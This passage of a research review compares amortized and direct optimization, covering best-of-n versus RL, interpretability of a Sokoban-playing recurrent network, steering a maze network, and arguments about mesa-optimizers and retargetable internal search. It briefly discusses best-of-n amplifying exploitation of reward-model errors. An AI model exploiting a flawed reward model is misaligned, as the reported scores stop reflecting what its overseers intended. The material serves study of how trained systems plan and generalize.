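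Dropping the old policy isn't a general solution either, since the humanoid planner of Byravan and colleagues failed without a policy to propose actions.

Some planners stay close to the old policy by design. In *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (Sikchi, Zhou and Held, 2020), the planner weights each action sequence in proportion to its probability under a prior times e^(score/η). The prior comes partly from the trained policy, and η controls how much the score counts. A sequence a thousand times less probable than another must score 6.9η higher to get the same weight. This weighting keeps the robot in situations where the learned values are reliable, which helps under the old objective but makes it harder to discover very different behavior.

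They also tested a mild change of objective by adding safety constraints when they deployed the planner in simulated navigation tasks. The method needed roughly a tenth as much experience as existing safe methods without a world model. Constraints suit lookahead well because the planner can check for violations within its horizon without relying on the old value function. A longer horizon isn't always better, though. The planner uses a learned world model, and their regret bound includes a model-error term that grows with the length of the plan.

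### Training on a reward model or selecting with it

Developers of language models have a similar choice. Both options use a reward model, a network that scores answers and is usually trained on people's judgments of which answers are better. Developers can amortize the search for high-scoring answers by using reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce them. Or they can leave the language model unchanged, sample n answers to each question and keep the one with the highest score. *RewardBench 2* (2025) classifies this second method, called best-of-n selection, as a way of using more computation at run time, because the language model's weights don't change.

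Only best-of-n can switch to a new reward model without retraining. It can also rescore answers that the language model has already written. But it can't select an answer that the model never produces. If a fraction p of the model's answers are good, the chance of at least one good answer among n is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With n = 100, this is 63% if p is 1%, but only 0.01% if p is one in a million. Selection can make any particular answer at most n times as likely, whereas training has no such limit.

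The number of samples needed to match the effect of training varies enormously between tasks. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) trained a language model to write programs that draw pictures, and estimated by extrapolation that the model from an early stage of training would need between a million and 100 million samples per picture to match later stages. For mathematics, the same paper cites an earlier estimate of only 100 to 1,000. A plausible explanation is that correct solutions to many of the mathematics problems already appeared occasionally before training, while good drawing programs were extremely rare.

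Results for image generators are also mixed. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) reports that using a vision-language model to select images raised the generator SANA 1.5's score to 0.96 on GenEval, which tests whether images match their descriptions. It also cites a study of another generator in which one sample after reinforcement learning matched or beat best-of-n.

Selection takes more computation per answer, so the better choice depends partly on how long the objective stays the same. *HyperAlign* (2026) trained a network to make the adjustments that other methods compute by optimization while generating each image. Training took 8 GPU-hours, and the total for 1,000 prompts was 8.83 hours, compared with 66 and 83 hours for two run-time methods. By the break-even formula, the trained network takes less total time than the faster of the two after about 123 prompts. If each new reward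 needed another 8 hours of training, someone who changed the reward every hundred prompts would use less time with that run-time method.

A larger n also gives the reward model more chances to be wrong. Suppose 1% of a language model's answers are bad but score above every good answer under the reward model. A single sample is one of these 1% of the time, but best-of-100 selects one 63% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, warns that best-of-n can make this exploitation of the reward model's errors worse. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) observed a similar problem with a 270-million-parameter language model, whose selected answers became less reliable on hard prompts as n increased. Training on a flawed reward model has the same weakness, but with best-of-n, developers who discover the flaw can replace the reward model immediately.

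The two methods can be combined by training on one reward and selecting with another, but training may reduce the variety that selection depends on. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) cites evidence that reinforcement learning on checkable problems raises the success rate of a single attempt, but that the original model solves more problems when both models get many attempts. If the trained model has stopped producing some kinds of answer because the old reward didn't favor them, a new reward model can't select them. The original model may then be better to sample from, even though its typical answer is worse.

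## Planning inside a recurrent Sokoban network

Tree search and gradient steps add computation outside a network. A recurrent network can also compute for longer by running the same layers again on its earlier output. Researchers have studied one recurrent network, which plays the puzzle game Sokoban, in enough detail to show how it builds a plan and which of its weights depend on the objective.

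### The game and the network

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box stands on a target. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push, such as into a corner, can make a level impossible to finish. The player therefore has to think ahead, even though the whole board is visible.

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza et al., 2019) introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. Each layer stores its memory in a stack of grids, called channels, that match the layout of the board, and updates each square from the contents of that square and its neighbors. The most studied version, DRC(3,3), has three layers and makes three passes through them, called ticks, before every move. The memory carries over between ticks and between moves.

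Guez and colleagues trained the network by model-free reinforcement learning, so it received rewards but no model of the game and no search procedure. The levels were 10×10 grids with four boxes. After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99% of new levels. A large network without recurrence solved 96%, and I2A, an architecture designed to simulate future moves, solved 84%.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC(3,3) for two billion steps. The network earned 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, lost 1 for pushing one off, earned 10 for finishing the level and lost 0.1 for every move. These rewards shaped its weights, but the network doesn't evaluate the rewards when it plays, so it is fully amortized no matter how many ticks it runs.

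### Evidence that the network refines a plan

Showing the network the same board for several steps, without carrying out its moves, gives it extra time to compute. Taufeeque and colleagues found that six of these thinking steps at the start of a level raised the solve rate by 4.7% on levels of medium difficulty. Without them, the network solved 76.6% of these levels, so if the increase is in percentage points, the extra time let it solve about a fifth of the levels it would otherwise have failed. Beyond 16 thinking steps, the solve rate fell slightly.

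The extra thinking steps mostly prevented premature pushes. Some levels were solved only with these steps. Without them, the network pushed the first box on those levels onto a target about four moves too early, which could block the remaining boxes.

Researchers study what changes during the extra time with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to extract a particular fact from a network's internal activity. Taufeeque and colleagues trained one to predict the direction in which a box would next leave each square. The probe identified at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. The plans it decoded became longer during thinking steps and matched the network's later moves more closely.

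Being able to read a plan from a network doesn't prove that the network uses it, so Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, changed the plan in a separately trained DRC. They built levels with a short route and a long route, and edited the network's memory to favor the long one. Edits to the player's route led the network to solve the level by the long route in 90–99% of cases, depending on the layer edited. Edits to a box's route succeeded in 56–81% of cases, and random edits of similar size in 4–34%.

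However, a network can hold a plan without refining it over time. Taufeeque and colleagues could read future box moves almost as accurately from a network without recurrence as from the recurrent one. The network without recurrence computes its whole plan afresh for each board position, and its plans improved from layer to layer but not from move to move.

In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) compared Sokoban networks that carry memory between moves with networks that don't, at roughly equal computation per move. The networks with memory reached their best scores with two to four layers, while those without it scored worse throughout and were still improving at 16 layers on the largest budget. A two-layer network with memory started with a less complete plan than a four-layer one but caught up within a few moves. The carried memory works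 much like a warm start, since the board barely changes between moves and most of the old plan still applies.

### How the benefit of thinking changes during training

If training amortizes planning, extra thinking time should become less useful on levels the network learns to handle quickly. Taufeeque and colleagues compared solve rates with eight thinking steps and with none throughout training. Most of the benefit from the extra steps appeared within the first 70 million training steps. On hard levels, the benefit then grew slightly and held steady after about 200 million steps, while on medium levels it slowly declined after that point.

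We would expect this from amortization, but there are other explanations. The share of medium levels that the network failed without extra time fell from 52% at 100 million steps to 23% at the end of training, so there were fewer failures left to fix. The network also learned to take extra time on its own.

It does this by pacing, which means walking in a circle and returning to the same square without touching a box, despite a penalty of 0.1 points per move. Most pacing happens in the first few moves of a level, and six thinking steps eliminated about 75% of these early circles. On hard levels, the accuracy score of the plan the probe read rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during pacing, compared with 0.60 at similar moments without it.

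Taufeeque and colleagues also retrained the network with an option to stand still for a smaller penalty. As that penalty fell, the network stood still more often, but its total time pacing and standing still stayed about the same. Training had therefore taught it to delay until its plan was better. *Looped Actor* (2026) builds variable computation into the architecture, using a transformer that repeats a block of layers more or fewer times depending on the state.

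### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, looked for the mechanism in the weights of the 2024 network. They inspected all 96 channels of its memory and found that 59 of them, the path channels, store planned movements. In a channel for pushing boxes right, for example, high activity on a square means a box on that square will be pushed right. Separate channels hold moves for the near and the more distant future, so two boxes can pass through the same square in different directions at different times.

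To test this reading, they erased what selected channels had stored from earlier steps and let the network recompute them from the current board. This removes long-term plans but keeps whatever the network can work out immediately:

| Channels erased | Number | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% |
| Random selection of path channels | 37 | 41.3% |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% |

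The plan grows through convolution kernels, small sets of weights that compute each square's new activity from the squares around it. The process has four parts:

1. Some kernels detect boxes, targets and the player, and start short pieces of path next to them.
2. Other kernels extend these pieces by one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The kernels for continuing straight are stronger than those for turning, so a path usually turns only when it can't go on.
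3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity. The same extension kernels spread it back along the path, which erases the dead end and lets an alternative grow.
4. If several directions compete on one square, the strongest suppresses the others.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the third part directly. On 512 levels, they found places where a piece of the plan had faded next to a square with negative activity, and they made that activity positive. The plan then persisted in 85% of cases in the long-term channels and 49% in the short-term channels, where negative activity also has other uses. Four other independently trained networks also had path channels and extension kernels.

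Bush and colleagues had already seen signs in their probes that the network searches from both ends, but this isn't easy to discover. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of AI agents without web access a trained planning network and asked them whether it forms plans. The agents recovered 75.8% of Bush and colleagues' main findings on average, but did not discover that the network plans from both ends.

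### Larger levels

Because the kernels work the same way on every square, the procedure should carry over to bigger boards. The network's output layers accept only 10×10 grids, so in 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues replaced them with a probe that chose the same move as those layers 77.9% of the time. In a public collection, this version solved 45% of the levels that fit within 10×10 and 13% of those larger in both dimensions. On zigzag corridors, it solved every level up to 15×15 and none larger, however many thinking steps it had.

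According to the 2025 analysis, more time didn't help because a path's activity fades as the path gets longer, and the kernels had learned to sustain it only over distances that occur on small boards. Multiplying the kernels that update the memory by 1.2 let the network solve zigzags up to 25×25 and one 40×40 level that it had failed before. The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but in its detailed results the network succeeded at 1.2, and the plan got stuck in a loop at 1.4.

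So part of the gap on large levels came from the strength of a few kernels, and the planning procedure was sound. Moving to larger levels is an instance shift, though, because the goal was still to push boxes onto targets.

### Evidence against a conventional search

A conventional search generates several plans, estimates the value of each and picks the best. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for separate values for competing plans in the network and found none. A probe could recover the network's estimate of its total future reward almost perfectly, but it probably did so by counting the squares on the planned route. The researchers concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search in the conventional sense.

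They also compared the number of thinking steps the network needed on each level with the number of positions examined by A*, a standard algorithm that explores the most promising partial solutions first. The two were at most weakly related, but levels that needed more thinking steps tended to have longer solutions. The mechanism found in 2025 may explain both results. If paths grow one square at a time all over the board at once, planning time should depend on the length of the route and much less on the number of alternatives.

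Some failures are surprisingly basic. On one level, the network tried indefinitely to put two boxes on the same target.

The 2025 paper is more favorable to the view that the network searches. It argues that activity in the path channels works somewhat like a value function, since targets add positive activity, obstacles add negative activity, and the network selects the strongest path. On this basis it calls the network a mesa-optimizer, a term for a trained system that pursues a goal through internal reasoning. Whether this process counts as search depends partly on how search is defined.

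If path activity is a value, it differs from the one that training rewarded. Every move costs 0.1 points, so a longer route should be worth less, but path activity doesn't account for length. The network usually takes the shorter route only because that route connects first. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this in a level with routes of 13 and 7 squares. They started the network with all but the last two squares of each route already planned, and it chose the longer route. When they left three squares of the longer route and two of the shorter route unplanned, it chose the shorter route.

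### What could be retargeted

The target squares are part of the network's input, so moving them changes only the problem instance. The network can plan for the new positions, as it does on every new level.

If the objective were instead to keep boxes off the targets, the reward would be −1 for covering a target, +1 for uncovering it, −10 for covering all four, and still −0.1 per move. No one seems to have tested a DRC this way. But like a chess network under a reversed winning rule, it would receive the same input as before, so it would make the same moves and remain competent at the old objective.

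More thinking would then tend to lower the score. Solving a level in 30 moves would score −17, while reaching the 120-move limit with three boxes on targets would score −15. Wandering until the limit without covering any target would score −12. The six thinking steps would therefore lower the score on the levels where they turned a failure into a solution. The network refines its plans at run time, but it does so according to the objective encoded in its weights.

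The mechanism suggests that an edit to change the network's objective could start with the kernels that begin paths at targets and the signals that stop a path when it reaches one, since both are built for the old goal, although this is also inference. Removing them would eliminate the backward half of the search, but it wouldn't make the network push boxes anywhere else. Changing the cost of moves might be even harder, because the preference for short routes comes from the speed at which paths grow and there is no stored cost to edit.

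The successful edits so far have changed the network's plan but not its goal. In Bush and colleagues' experiments, the network still pushed the boxes onto the targets, but by a longer route. Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that when they stopped enforcing a poor plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed it.

### Redirecting a maze network

Edits have come closer to changing the goal in a simpler network. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. In training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5×5 region. When Mini and colleagues placed it elsewhere and the network had to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner, the network reached the cheese in about 71% of mazes. Its choice depended partly on how close the cheese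 was.

About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked the position of the cheese. Mini and colleagues took one of these channels and set a single activation, out of 32,768 in the layer, to a high value. The agent then often ignored the real cheese and went to the place in the maze that matched the edited activation.

The edits gave only partial control over the agent. In 13×13 mazes, the average probability per step that the agent would move along the direct path to the chosen square was 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all 11. If the probability were 0.695 at every step, the agent would complete a ten-step path without deviating only 2.6% of the time, though it could still arrive after a detour. Squares far from the route to the top-right corner were harder to target. Moving the cheese itself worked better than any of the edits, so the network probably tracks the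 cheese in other ways too.

Mini and colleagues also computed how the network's activity differed with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. With a similar edit for the top-right corner, adding it attracted the agent but subtracting it had no effect.

Most of these edits seem to change where the network represents the cheese, or whether it represents the cheese at all. In that sense, they resemble changing the problem instance, but inside the network instead of in its input. They work because the network has already learned to reach a marked location. They couldn't make it take, say, the route with the fewest turns.

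The Sokoban network might allow the same kind of edit. Eight of its channels mainly mark the positions of targets, and writing a false target into them might make the network push a box to a chosen square. But the encoded board feeds into all three layers at every tick, so the network would keep starting paths from the real targets, and the edit would have to suppress those paths too.

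## What the gap can and cannot show about search inside a network

Researchers learned how the Sokoban network plans by reading and editing its memory. Measuring an amortization gap is much easier, since it takes only the network's answers and a solver's answers to compare them with. If the gap also showed whether a network searches, it would help predict what the network will do under a new objective.

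### Millidge's argument

In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022), Beren Millidge argued that direct and amortized optimizers are dangerous in different ways. With enough computation, a direct optimizer can behave in ways that have nothing in common with its past behavior. For example, a chess program that searches needs only the rules and a lot of computing time to find moves that nobody has played. An amortized system's behavior depends on how well its network generalizes from the solutions it has seen. Millidge doubts that networks can generalize arbitrarily far from their training data, so he expects an amortized system to keep behaving much as it has in the past.

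Direct and amortized optimizers also differ when computation is unlimited. A direct optimizer finds the best solution, while an amortized one reproduces the distribution of solutions implied by its training data. In Millidge's example, someone asks a language model for a textbook from 2100 that explains how to align AI. The training text contains no such book, only people's guesses about what one might contain. A model that predicts the text better will therefore imitate those guesses better, and it could produce the real book only by generalizing wrongly in a lucky way.

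If the training data make dangerous behavior very improbable, more computation should make an amortized system safer, and the main remaining risk is misgeneralization. Developers can also influence such a system through its dataset, whereas with a powerful direct optimizer everything depends on the reward function. Millidge expects future systems to be hybrids that are mostly amortized, as he thinks humans are. People act on habit in familiar situations or when distracted, and plan when a problem is new and they have the energy.

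Some of the evidence fits this picture, such as the chess network that stayed close to its training by making standard opening moves in Chess960. But staying close to past behavior does not help when the objective changes, especially when the reward is reversed.

Millidge also cautions that, for some problems, the best way to predict the solution may be to solve the problem, so training an amortized system could produce a direct optimizer inside the network. People would then overestimate the system's safety and underestimate how far it can generalize. He was unsure how likely this is, but thought the networks of the time made it difficult because they pass each input once through a fixed number of layers, with no loops and no support for branching. He also thought language models might carry out a search through the text they generate, since they read their own output back in.

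That obstacle matters less now, because the Sokoban network has loops and language models often write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

### Replies to Millidge

A reader commented on Millidge's essay that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimizer needs. The belief that it needs loops comes from familiar graph-search algorithms, but feed-forward networks can compute a very wide range of functions.

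A fixed depth doesn't rule out long plans. If each layer extends a path by one square, a 16-layer network can plan only 16 squares ahead. If each layer instead joins neighboring pieces of path, doubling their length, 16 layers could in principle cover 2¹⁶, or 65,536, squares. The network would have to be wide enough to store all the pieces, and training would have to produce this solution.

The same reader suggested that language models must do something close to search, because they imitate goal-directed people so well. Another reader disagreed, arguing that after enough training, a network could have learned rules of thumb that produce goal-directed behavior without comparing alternatives. Neither reader could settle this from behavior alone.

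Another objection was that modeling a distribution doesn't make a system harmless, because anything can be described as modeling a distribution. For instance, a program that searches a map for the shortest route perfectly models a distribution that gives that route a probability of 1 and every other route a probability of 0, but this description isn't enough to predict what the program will do when a bridge closes. The critic suspected that Millidge had mistaken the way present-day networks happen to generalize for a property of amortization in general. A defender later replied that Millidge's textbook example does rule something out, so the category has some content.

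The textbook example is convincing for a model that only reproduces its data's distribution. But the training loss measures the model's behavior only on inputs that occur in training. Many networks that behave differently on other inputs would have the same training loss, and which one training produces depends on the architecture and the training method. The critic therefore seems right that the safety argument depends on generalization.

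Millidge also expected scaling laws, which predict how a network's loss falls with more data and computation, to make behavior on unfamiliar inputs predictable. A reader objected that errors on these inputs will probably shrink as models grow, but it's hard to say by how much because nobody can list every possible unfamiliar dataset. In terms of the frequency bound, a scaling law predicts the average Σ p(x)g(x), and an instance with p(x) = 0 contributes nothing to it. The measurements so far don't follow one pattern either. A larger encoder had a larger gap on held-out digits, while a larger routing network had a smaller gap on bigger maps.

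Another reply concerned reinforcement learning, where extra computation mostly provides more experience. If an agent explores enough, its data will eventually include the unwanted solutions that a direct optimizer would have found, and the agent can learn to repeat them. Removing these solutions from the data might be as hard as keeping a search away from them. This weakens the contrast between direct and amortized optimization most for systems like AlphaGo Zero, which train their networks on the results of their own search.

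### Wentworth's case for general-purpose search

John Wentworth, who proposed redirecting the search inside an AI system, has also argued that training on varied problems tends to produce general-purpose search, meaning a process that takes any of a wide range of goals and returns a plan that does well on that goal.

Such a process doesn't have to list complete plans and score them. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store might look for a free hour first, because time is the tightest constraint, and then choose whichever store is closest to where they will be. The A* algorithm also avoids listing whole routes. It extends the partial route with the lowest value of

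g + h

where g is the cost so far and h is an estimate of the cost still to come. One can often generate h by ignoring some of the constraints. In a maze without walls, for example, the remaining distance is a straight line, which is a useful estimate for the real maze too.

Wentworth gives two reasons to expect training to produce something like this. First, he thinks training favors compact solutions, and one general procedure takes less space than many special ones. Second, search is recursive. A planner looking for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle may first need a route to Sacramento, which is the same problem with a different destination. So even a network with one final goal would benefit from a search that accepts many goals. Retargeting the network would then mean replacing only the goal of the outermost search. He thinks the old heuristics could often stay because they depend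 more on the environment than on the goal, as with straight-line distance, which helps with any pair of endpoints.

Skeptics reply that search takes a lot of computation. A model that can do 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but then most of the work is generating good candidates, and replacing the goal used to choose among them may not change which candidates appear. AlphaGo Zero's search has this problem when its old policy gives a necessary move a very low probability. Skeptics also ask why a network trained for a single goal wouldn't develop many shortcuts specific to that goal, which would make it more efficient. And they dispute the argument from compactness, because training may favor small weights rather than short programs, and it is unsettled how closely the two are related.

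The Sokoban network partly supports both sides. The same kernels extend paths for every box and target, the kind of reuse Wentworth predicts. But while the locations of the targets are inputs, whether covering a target is good or bad is fixed in the weights.

The recursion argument explains only why a network would accept the kinds of goals that come up as subgoals in training. Reaching Sacramento is a subgoal of reaching Seattle, but taking few left turns is never a subgoal of finding the shortest route. A network could therefore search very flexibly for routes between places but be unable to accept a different standard for what makes a route good.

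### How many objectives make a search retargetable?

Suppose researchers find a circuit in a transformer that can minimize any of three measures of error, depending on the prompt. Does it count as retargetable? What if there is no prompt and they must change one of the network's parameters to switch measures? One discussion of Wentworth's definition raised both questions and suggested that there may be no sharp boundary.

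A small example makes the difficulty clearer. Take the numbers 0, 0, 1, 2 and 12, and choose one number y to represent them all. The best y depends on how one measures error:

| Objective to minimize | Best y |
|---|---|
| Sum of the absolute errors | 1 (the median) |
| Sum of the squared errors | 3 (the mean) |
| Largest single error | 6 (halfway between the extremes) |

A circuit could store the formulas for the median, the mean and the midpoint, and use the prompt to choose one. Another circuit could start with a guess and improve it under whichever measure the prompt describes. Both would have a gap of zero on all three objectives.

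A fourth objective would distinguish the stored formulas from the circuit that improves a guess. If the penalty for guessing too high is three times the penalty for guessing too low by the same amount, the best y is 0, with a total penalty of 15, compared with 18 for y = 1. The stored formulas return 1, 3 or 6, while the circuit can reach 0 if the prompt can express the new objective and the circuit can use it.

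It makes more sense to ask which objectives a system can be retargeted to, and how much has to change to retarget it. Changing the prompt takes little effort, and changing one parameter takes only slightly more for someone who knows which one to change. Retraining most of the circuit amounts to building a new one. One can measure the effort by how many examples the network needs to learn the new objective, compared with how many a network starting from random weights needs.

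Improving an answer step by step isn't enough for retargetability either. Take this update, where x is the input:

y ← y(1.5 − xy²/2)

The update y ← y(3 − xy²)/2 is one step of Newton's method for finding 1/√x. With x = 4 and a starting guess of y = 0.4, it gives 0.472, then 0.498, approaching the correct answer of 0.5. The procedure is an optimizer because each step reduces the difference between x and 1/y². But it never calculates that difference or stores an objective that could be replaced, so making it find cube roots would require a different update. Part of the Sokoban network may work like this, since the network tends to choose short routes without storing a cost for each move.

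A common definition in AI safety counts a system as an optimizer only if it searches through candidates using an objective it explicitly represents, which would exclude Newton's update. That definition suits the question of retargeting, but a network that doesn't meet it can still improve with more computation.

### What a gap says about the mechanism

The amortization gap depends only on a network's answers. Two networks that give the same answers have the same gap, whatever happens inside them.

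In the taxi problem, a planner could have no amortization gap without doing any search. Manhattan's 4,580 intersections give about 21 million pairs of a current position and a destination. Three bits can record one of eight compass directions, so a table with the best next turn for every pair would take up about 8 megabytes. A planner that only looked up turns in this table would find the shortest route on every trip, even after random detours, because the table covers every position, but closing one bridge would make many of its entries wrong.

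A small gap is better evidence against a lookup table when there are too many instances to list, as there are in chess. But it doesn't show whether the network searches or applies a large set of general rules. The chess network that solved kinds of puzzles removed from its training data must have learned something general, but it could have learned to predict very accurately which moves tend to work, without searching.

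A large gap after the objective changes is just as ambiguous. If nothing in the input describes the change, as in Horde, the network can't respond to it, whether it searches, applies rules or reads from a table. The gap then measures only how badly the old answers score under the new objective, not how the network produced them.

A small gap after a change of objective can mislead in the opposite direction. The shortest route is often also the quickest, so a taxi network that has learned nothing about travel times may seem to have adapted to them.

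Even a system that does search, and has the right objective, can have a large gap because its heuristics are out of date. Suppose A* has to minimize left turns but still uses straight-line distance in kilometers as its estimate h. Two streets lead away from the start:

- Street A leads to an intersection 2 km from the destination. The rest of that route requires three left turns and never goes further than 2 km from the destination.
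- Street B leads to an intersection 6 km from the destination. The rest of that route requires no left turns.

The score g + h is 2 at A and 6 at B, so the search follows A. The score never exceeds 3 + 2 = 5 along that route, so A* reaches the destination without exploring beyond B. It returns a route with three left turns when a route with none exists. Setting h to zero would fix the mistake, but the search would then examine many more intersections.

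The objective used to measure the gap can also be hard to choose. Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* points out that a system which acts without comparing options may have no explicit objective, so an observer has to infer one, and no single choice is correct. For example, a thermostat might turn on the heating below 20 °C. Its objective could be to keep the room at 20 °C, or just to prevent the room from getting colder than that. In winter the two objectives look the same. On a summer day when the room is at 30 °C, it is 10 degrees too warm under the first objective but fully meets the second. Measuring the gap under either objective can't show which of them, if either, the thermostat was designed to meet.

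### A test that separates the possibilities

A better test would give the network the objective as an input, then vary the instance, the objective and the amount of computation separately. Sokoban would be convenient for this. The input could include a value for each target square, and the score could be the total value of the targets covered at the end, minus a small penalty for each move. During training, the values would vary between 0 and 1.

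Before any other test, researchers should change the values on a familiar board and check that the network's moves change too. The network might ignore the values, as some robot models ignored their instructions.

They would then test familiar and unfamiliar boards, each with familiar and unfamiliar objectives. The unfamiliar objectives should include new combinations of values between 0 and 1 and a new kind of objective, such as one with negative values, which make some targets worth avoiding. To change only the objective, the test should use levels whose best solutions under the new objective pass through positions that were common in training.

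The reference solver can be exact if the levels are small. With two boxes and 30 open squares, there are 435 × 28 = 12,180 arrangements of the boxes and the player, few enough that the solver can compute the best possible score from every one.

The raw gap would still be hard to interpret, because some objectives are simply harder than others. A copy of the network retrained on the new objective shows how well the same architecture can do. At the other extreme is a planner that ignores the supplied values. As Ollivier's result implies, the best such planner optimizes the average of the training objectives. Let G be the shortfall from the reference solver under the new objective. A retargeting score can then compare all three:

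R = (G_ignore − G_network) / (G_ignore − G_retrained)

R is 0 if the network does no better than a planner that ignores the new objective, and 1 if it does as well as the retrained copy. R is negative if using the new objective makes the network do worse than ignoring it. In the quadratic example with x = 2, if w moves from 1 to 3 and the retrained copy is exact, the fixed answer of 1 has an excess cost of 1 and an R of 0. The map that extrapolated to −1 had an excess cost of 9, so its R is −8. One gradient step on the new objective, starting from the fixed answer, reduced the excess cost to 0.04, for an R of 0.96.

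The score is meaningful only if solutions that ignore the new objective do substantially worse on it. If the old and new objectives have nearly the same best solutions, the denominator is close to zero.

For each test, the network would also get varying amounts of extra time, as in the experiments with thinking steps. These are the results to expect on familiar boards:

| Mechanism | R for new values between 0 and 1 | R for negative values | Effect of extra computation under the new objective |
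|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed map, which ignores the values | About 0 | About 0 | None |
| Objective-conditioned map | Near 1 | Hard to predict, possibly below 0 | Little or none |
| Internal search with a fixed objective | About 0 | About 0 | Better solutions to the old objective, so R may fall |
| Internal search that uses the supplied values | Near 1 | Near 1 if the heuristics still help | R rises |

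On unfamiliar boards with familiar objectives, both kinds of internal search should lose less than the maps do and, unlike the maps, should recover part of the loss when given extra computation. Changing the board and the objective together then shows whether the two kinds of failure add up or make each other worse.

Testing with new values between 0 and 1 can't distinguish an objective-conditioned map from a search that uses the values, because both should do well. Negative values give the best chance of distinguishing them, especially if R starts low and rises steadily with more computation. If R stays low, the network may be a map, or it may be a search whose heuristics never lead it to the right plans. Retraining could help tell these apart, because a network with a working search and poor heuristics should need fewer examples to learn the new objective than a network that starts from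 random weights. However, good general features would also speed up learning.

A high R wouldn't prove that a network compares alternatives the way a conventional search does. If a new version of the Sokoban network learned to scale the activity at each target by its value, a target with a negative value might act like a wall, and the plan would avoid it. The network would then have handled a new kind of objective by extending a simple rule that happened to work. We couldn't infer from this whether it would also handle a reward for arranging the boxes in a line, but the path channels would be a sensible place to look for the answer.

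Parts of this test already exist. Di Ventura and colleagues changed the reward on a grid small enough to compute each error term exactly, and Taufeeque and colleagues varied the thinking time of a network with a fixed objective. Combining the two would mostly require training a recurrent network on many rewards.

The test is harder to apply to large language models. A prompt can state the objective, and the length of the reasoning sets the amount of computation, but the models' training text is so broad that it's hard to be sure that an objective is new to them. Randomly generated scoring rules would help, since they almost certainly never appeared in any text and a program can score the answers exactly. Retraining a copy for each rule would take a lot of computation, so researchers would probably have to use smaller models or only a few rules.
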